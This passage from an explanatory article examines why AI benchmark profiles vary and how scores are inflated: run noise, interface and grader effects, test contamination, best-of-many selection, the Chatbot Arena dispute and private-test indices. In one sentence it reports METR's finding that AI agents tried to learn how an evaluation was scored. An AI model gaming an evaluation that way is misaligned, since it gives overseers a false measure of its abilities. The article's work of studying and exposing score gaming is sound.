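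The order of the models changed too, and small differences between leading models were the least likely to appear on both routes. The correlation between the models' rankings by the two routes averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where they were all between 93% and 96%.

Most of the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since 42 of the 63 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The cause is unclear. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy in a smaller test, and the hour and day of the requests explained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the website and the API were using exactly the same model, so some of the gaps may reflect a difference between models.

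The researchers also added the hidden instructions that companies are thought to place before each chat. This brought the API's consistency close to the website's, but the average accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4, counting gaps in both directions as positive. Some scores changed much more. GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0% on HellaSwag, but only from 94.4% to 90.6% on MMLU.

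### Daily runs and model updates

Companies can change a model without changing its name, so a profile may be out of date within weeks. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) watched for such changes with a cheap set of about 100 tests in 11 groups, including naming birds from photographs, decoding ciphers and counting clothes in a closet. They tested most models daily from 17 to 31 August 2026, and the more expensive ones less often.

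Scores went up and down from day to day, with no consistent trend for any model. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on 17 August but worse on 23 and 26 August. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release.

Randomness in the answers could produce the same swings. The two models' averages were 73% and 72%. Suppose each model passes 20 of the 100 tests half the time, and its other results never change. Its daily score would then typically vary by about 2.2 points, and a model with a true lead of one point would fall behind on nearly four days in ten, even if neither model was updated.

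The groups are even less stable, because each has only 5 to 12 tests. In a group of ten tests, one changed answer moves the score by 10 points.

During a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score on the 26th and scored lower the next day. On the 29th, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The update may have caused the drop, but an unusually good day is often followed by a worse one even without an update. Running the test several times each day would help distinguish these explanations, because an update should produce a larger difference between days than between runs on the same day.

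Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also cite a much larger change found by other researchers. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

### Graders and scoring programs

A change in scoring can change a profile even when the model's answers stay the same. In the first version of the Atlas, GPT-oss-120B's confidence seemed unusually poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. But 980 of its 1,500 answers included no readable confidence, and the scoring program had filled in 50 for each of them. Without those answers, the AUROC was 0.80. Repeating the test with the same program would probably have reproduced the mistake.

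GardenBench has a similar weakness because it counts an answer as wrong if the model adds any explanation. Anthropic's models often added one, which may be why Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on ciphers while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 73%.

Some benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which adds another source of randomness. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports results from grading the same short answers repeatedly. For the most stable grader, the reliability of the averaged scores was 0.992, yet two runs gave an answer exactly the same score only 72% of the time.

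Graders can also favour particular models. If a grader gives one model three points too many, adding questions won't remove the advantage. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only more graders can reduce this error.

Results can also depend on which people do the grading. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a benchmark in which three people rated emojis that models had chosen for 290 sentences. Leaving out one rater could move Claude 3 Haiku from first place to last. Reaching the usual reliability threshold of 0.8 would take 27 raters.

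None of these studies varied everything that could change a profile:

| Source of variation | Who varied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in answers | Oliveira; Wang and colleagues | Correlation of at least 0.93 between identical repeats; 95% to 97% agreement between runs |
| Choice of items | Cacioli, by splitting the test; Oliveira, by revising one task | Median correlation of 0.16 between half-test profiles; changes of up to 12 points |
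| Prompt wording | Wang and colleagues, for hidden instructions only | Little change in the average gap, large changes on some benchmarks |
| Grader | *Two Emojis of Difference*, by leaving out one rater | A different winner in two of three cases |
| Interface | Wang and colleagues | 3.4 points higher through the API |
| Model updates | Nobody separately | Possible effect on GLM-5's second run and on GardenBench |

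The table leaves out Ai2's repeated runs of BenchMIRT and the agreement between ADeLe's raters, because neither involved testing the models again.

### How many items and runs

Researchers can plan such tests using generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics. They first estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, then calculate how reliable the result would be with more items, prompts or runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method for language models that rate people's writing, but the method works equally well for models taking a test.

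Take a model that gets 80% of a domain's questions right and whose runs agree on 97% of them. The total variance per question is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Randomness between runs accounts for half the rate of disagreement, or 0.015. The remaining 0.145 comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. The standard error is therefore:

standard error = √((0.145 + 0.015 / runs) / questions)

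| Questions per domain | Runs | Standard error of a domain score | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |

The last two rows require the same number of answers, but adding new questions helps far more than repeating old ones. Repeating questions helps more when a model's answers change between runs. On the chat website, GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs agreed on only 77.5% of WinoGrande items, so randomness between runs accounted for about 60% of the variance.

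A test needs about 250 questions in each of two domains to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 10-point gap between them at the usual 5% significance level. A 5-point gap takes about 1,000 per domain. These figures are for two domains chosen in advance, and picking out the largest gap among ten domains takes more questions. They also assume that the score is the percentage of right answers. For a measure like the AUROC in the Atlas, the number of errors matters more than the number of questions.

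By this standard, the groups in GardenBench and the tasks in the Metacognitive Probe are far too small to show anything but very large gaps. The benchmarks in the interface study can show gaps of 10 to 17 points.

Three to five runs are probably enough for short questions like these. The main purpose of repeating them is to find out how much the answers vary. Testers should also try several prompt wordings, because the effect of a particular wording doesn't average out as they add questions. They should use the same interface as the people who will rely on the profile, and repeat part of the test whenever the company updates the model.

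## How scores are gamed and what protects a profile

Random variation is about as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but companies want high scores, and several common practices raise them without a matching gain in ability. A company may train a model on the test's questions or on close copies of them. It may test many versions of the model and report only the best result, tune the model to the grader's preferences, or publish the score from the most favourable settings. None of this requires bad faith. Questions can get into training data by accident, and picking the best of several versions is a normal part of building a model. AI agents may also look for ways to score well. METR found in August 2026 that agents had tried to find out how an evaluation was scored.

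### Training on the test

Even one copy of a test in a model's training data can affect its results on that test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment that added the MATH test set to the training data of small models. More training normally reduces a model's error, but only down to a floor that no amount of computing would remove. With a single copy of the test in the data, the models' error fell below the estimated floor. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The experiment used one benchmark, and its largest model had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in leading models.

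Companies try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem in different words. They searched Olmo 3's training data, which Ai2 publishes, covering 1% of the general text and all the data from later training stages.

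A search found at least one duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set drawn from programming competitions. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The search also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reported results. Ai2 has since fixed that error.

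The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and almost any large collection of code includes a program that does this. A model that learned from such a program has learned to code in the ordinary way, even if it has also seen the answer to a test question.

Outsiders can rarely repeat this kind of search because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, most companies don't publish their training data. Benchmark makers can plant canaries, unique strings that show up later if a model has trained on the test, but only before they publish the test.

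### The best of ten versions

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 80%, and gives each one the same 100-question test. The standard error of each score is 4 points. The highest of ten values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will be about 86%. If the company publishes only that score, the model will look about six points better than it is.

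| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Best score when the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 82% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 89% |

The calculation treats the versions' errors as independent. A longer test reduces the problem. With 1,000 questions, the best of ten versions would score only about 2 points too high.

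Selection can also change the shape of a profile. Suppose each of the ten versions answers 100 questions in each of ten domains. If the company picks the version with the best total, the domain scores will be about 2 points too high on average. If it picks the version with the best reasoning score, reasoning will be 6 points too high and the other nine domains will be about right, giving the profile a false peak. A company could also report the best score in each domain, whichever version produced it. All ten scores would then be about 6 points too high, and no single version would have that profile.

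### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The best-known argument about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On the usual scale, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests. The chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with a rival model in place of a question.

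Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They used records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

Companies could test unreleased models on the site under false names, see the results, and leave the scores of versions they dropped unpublished. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for vision. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the company with the 27 versions then made one model public, which ranked second, but it doesn't name the company.

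The estimates of how much this helped are inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the simulation section gives about 50 points from testing 20. For picking the best version to produce these gains, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and only 27 in the second. The estimated gain depends almost entirely on the spread that the researchers assumed.

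Arena made this objection in its reply, calling the variance in the simulation arbitrary. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. An 11-point gain from 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. If the versions are equally good, Arena's estimate is much better than the simulation's.

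But the versions may not be equally good. If voters really do prefer one of the 27, it will keep its lead when new votes come in. Arena sees this as a benefit, because its site helps companies find their best model. That is fair if the reader wants to know what voters prefer, but less reassuring if the reader takes the score as a measure of general ability.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was only noise because the margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since margins of about 21 points imply that two identical models will typically finish about 12 points apart. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that enters two copies and discards the lower score gains about 6 points on average from the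 noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

### Tuning to the voters

Llama 4 also shows how a company can tune a model to suit the grader's preferences. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the publicly released version. The customised model's score may have accurately measured how much voters liked its answers, but it would have misled readers who took it for the public version's score. Collecting more votes on the customised model wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

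Companies can also learn voters' tastes from the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. In their experiment, increasing the site's share of the fine-tuning data from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the site itself. It is still good evidence that training on prompts similar to a test's can raise the score much more than it improves the model generally.

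The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy, while Arena said it had published its rules in March 2024. Willison (2024) quotes an April 2024 statement that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. So private testing was public knowledge, but the quoted passage doesn't cover testing many versions at once or withholding the results. Arena also said the service was open to everyone and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no academic group using the service.

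LMArena changed several rules afterwards. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it began to list retired models publicly on 15 June 2025, after Singh and colleagues complained that it had dropped 205 models without notice. Under an interim rule, if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the published score was provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from 18 September 2025, which marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

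If the site adds new votes to the old ones, the effect of early luck fades only gradually. A version that starts 17 points too high after 1,000 votes would still be about 6 points too high after another 2,000. Counting only the new votes would remove that error at once.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that releases a model early on the site must confirm that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Together, the rules deal with luck and swapped models, but a company can still search for the version voters like best, because it may test several, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones it doesn't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be public and for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

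### An index built mostly on private tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has tried to prevent gaming by keeping questions secret. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40%, with the stated aim of making the index harder to game. For version 5, released on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share to 60%, the first time that private material made up most of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests:

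| Test | What the model does | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work in business software | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | No |
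| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |

If the questions are private, companies can't download them for training and models can't look up the answers online. But a tester who uses a company's API has to send the company the questions and trust it not to keep them. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from writing similar questions of its own.

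Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. For version 5, Artificial Analysis revised questions in AA-Omniscience that were ambiguous or wrong. Outsiders can find such errors in a public test, but with a private test they have to trust the owner, which may have its own interests. Artificial Analysis wrote two of the private tests, which make up 30% of the index. Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, wrote FrontierCode.

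A partial solution is to publish a sample of the questions so that outsiders can see what they are like. Artificial Analysis did this with AA-Omniscience, choosing the sample so that models would do about equally well on the public and private parts. If a later model does much better on the public part, it was probably trained on those questions.

In version 5, the best open-weight model (with weights still awaiting release) was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points in version 4.3. The wider gap is more likely due to new and harder tasks than to developers losing the chance to train on private questions, because the gap was largest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

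### Flattering settings

Keeping the questions private doesn't stop anyone from reporting a score from a favourable setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the new index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, and the maximum setting cost about ten times as much per task. The 23-point difference is much larger than the model's one-point lead over the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who sees 58 and then uses the low-effort setting will get a much weaker model than expected.

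According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch's index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across effort levels and hosting companies. This is a reasonable way to estimate the most a model can do, but it gives an advantage to models tested in many settings, for the same reason that testing many versions does. A model's highest scores in mathematics and coding may also come from different settings.

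Testing a model at higher effort can raise some scores in its profile much more than others. On Humanity's First Exam, extra effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 in vision. A company that tests the model at high effort would therefore report a more uneven profile than one that tests it at low effort.

### Whether an uneven profile exposes training on a test

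If a model has trained on one test, its score there should be higher than its other abilities would predict. A profile might therefore reveal the training as an isolated peak. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions. They then tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark:

| Training material | Score on the other half, before and after | Related benchmark | Its score, before and after |
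|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66.0% → 87.3% | TrueDetective | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworked copies | 66.0% → 87.9% | TrueDetective | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% → 43.4% | ARC-Challenge | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% → 48.8% | HumanEval | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworked copies | 46.4% → 53.6% | HumanEval | 55.3% → 67.0% |

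The MuSR results fit the pattern expected from contamination. Olmo 3's score rose by more than 20 points, even on questions it hadn't trained on, while its score on a related test, TrueDetective, hardly changed. But TrueDetective was a poor comparison because Olmo 3 scored little better than guessing on it both before and after training, so the test couldn't show a small improvement. ARC-Challenge isn't an ideal comparison for ZebraLogic either, since it asks about science and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

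The last row shows how a profile could fail to reveal the training. A model trained on reworked copies of MBPP problems improved its score more on HumanEval, another programming test, than on MBPP itself. Someone who saw only the results would probably conclude, perhaps correctly, that the model had become better at programming.

The researchers also tried a smaller amount, adding 500 reworked MuSR problems to a training set of 10,000 examples. Each question in one half of MuSR had four copies, the rate they had estimated for MBPP problems in Olmo 3's data. Three models trained with the copies scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without them. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without the copies got worse during training. The copies also made up 5% of the training set, which is a lot for a single benchmark.

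An isolated peak doesn't prove contamination, because specialisation produces one too. In the MuSR experiment, the model did as well on new questions as on those it had trained on, so it had learned to solve that kind of problem and hadn't just memorised answers. That skill is useful to someone with many such problems, but the score is misleading as a measure of general reasoning. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a gain on SWE-bench shows that a model is better at fixing reported software problems, and that claims about coding in general need tests of several other kinds of work.

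Other checks also compare a suspicious result with a cleaner one. According to *CleanScore* (2026), ConStat compares a model with reference models on both the suspect benchmark and reference benchmarks. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that training raised scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems from public sources, and by 5.7 points on a private test. The near-equal gains suggest the training didn't leak answers to the public problems. But the comparison can't detect answers the model had memorised before this training, since those would raise its scores both before and after it.

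Ho and colleagues looked for gaming across the whole field by estimating models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which major AI companies had reported results and once from benchmarks on which none had. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher on average, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against very large gaming across the industry, but it doesn't rule out gaming by any particular company. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Models may also have been trained on benchmarks that no company reports.

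Analysts can also look for odd patterns within a single test. A student who misses easy questions but solves hard ones may have seen some of the answers. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) describes person-fit statistics, which psychometricians use to find such patterns and which are an established tool for detecting fraud. These statistics are harder to interpret for language models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied one to models taking medical tests and found that unusual patterns were most common among weak models. Using such patterns to detect cheating would therefore flag many models that did not cheat but are weak at medicine.

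An odd profile is thus a good reason to retest the model with new questions. Testers could use ADeLe's demand levels to write questions with the same demand profile as the old ones. If the model does much worse on the new set, contamination becomes a more likely explanation for its earlier score than a real strength.

### How well each scheme resists gaming

Training on the questions can change an ADeLe ability estimate a lot, although changing the mix of easy and hard questions has little effect. Suppose k is 1 and a model succeeds on half the natural sciences items at level 4, then memorises the answers to 30% of the items at every level. It would answer 65% of the items correctly at level 4 and 49% at level 5, so its estimated ability would rise from 4 to about 4.9 without any gain in scientific knowledge. ADeLe's items come from public benchmarks, so a model could be trained on them by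 accident.

ADeLe's atypicality scale, which rates how unlikely it is that an item has appeared elsewhere, offers some protection. Testers can use it to compare a model's success on familiar and unfamiliar items with otherwise similar demands. But the rater sees only the question and doesn't know what a model trained on. A very original puzzle keeps its high atypicality rating even after thousands of websites have copied it. The scale therefore identifies stock questions better than it detects leaks.

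DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, has the strictest requirements. It calls for held-out tasks and an independent audit of both tasks and results. Humanity's First Exam partly follows this approach, since Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about 20% of them. However, the experiments on MuSR suggest that training on the public questions, particularly on many variations of them written by a company, could also raise scores on the hidden ones, so the gap between public and hidden scores might stay small. Google DeepMind also holds the hidden questions for a test on which its own models compete, so an independent audit would be especially useful.

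| Scheme | What makes gaming harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | Changing the mix of items has little effect | Models can memorise its public items |
| AGI score | Testers can replace leaked questions | Testers have much freedom in choosing questions and judging answers |
| DeepMind's framework | Private tasks and an independent audit | Many of the tests don't exist yet |
| OECD's scales | No fixed set of questions to train on | Experts rely partly on published benchmark results |
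| Epoch's index | One inflated score has little effect among many | It uses each model's best score across settings |
| BenchMIRT | It can identify questions that measure something unintended | It can't tell a memorised answer from a solved problem |
| Humanity's First Exam | About 80% of the questions are hidden | Training on the public questions may help with the hidden ones |

None of these designs stops a company from testing many versions and publishing the best profile. Hidden questions don't help, because the company needs only the scores to choose. Testers could ask the company to name the version and settings in advance. They could also let it choose after testing, then retest that version on new questions and publish only the second result. In the example of ten equal versions, the winner would score 86% on the first test and, on average, 80% on the second.
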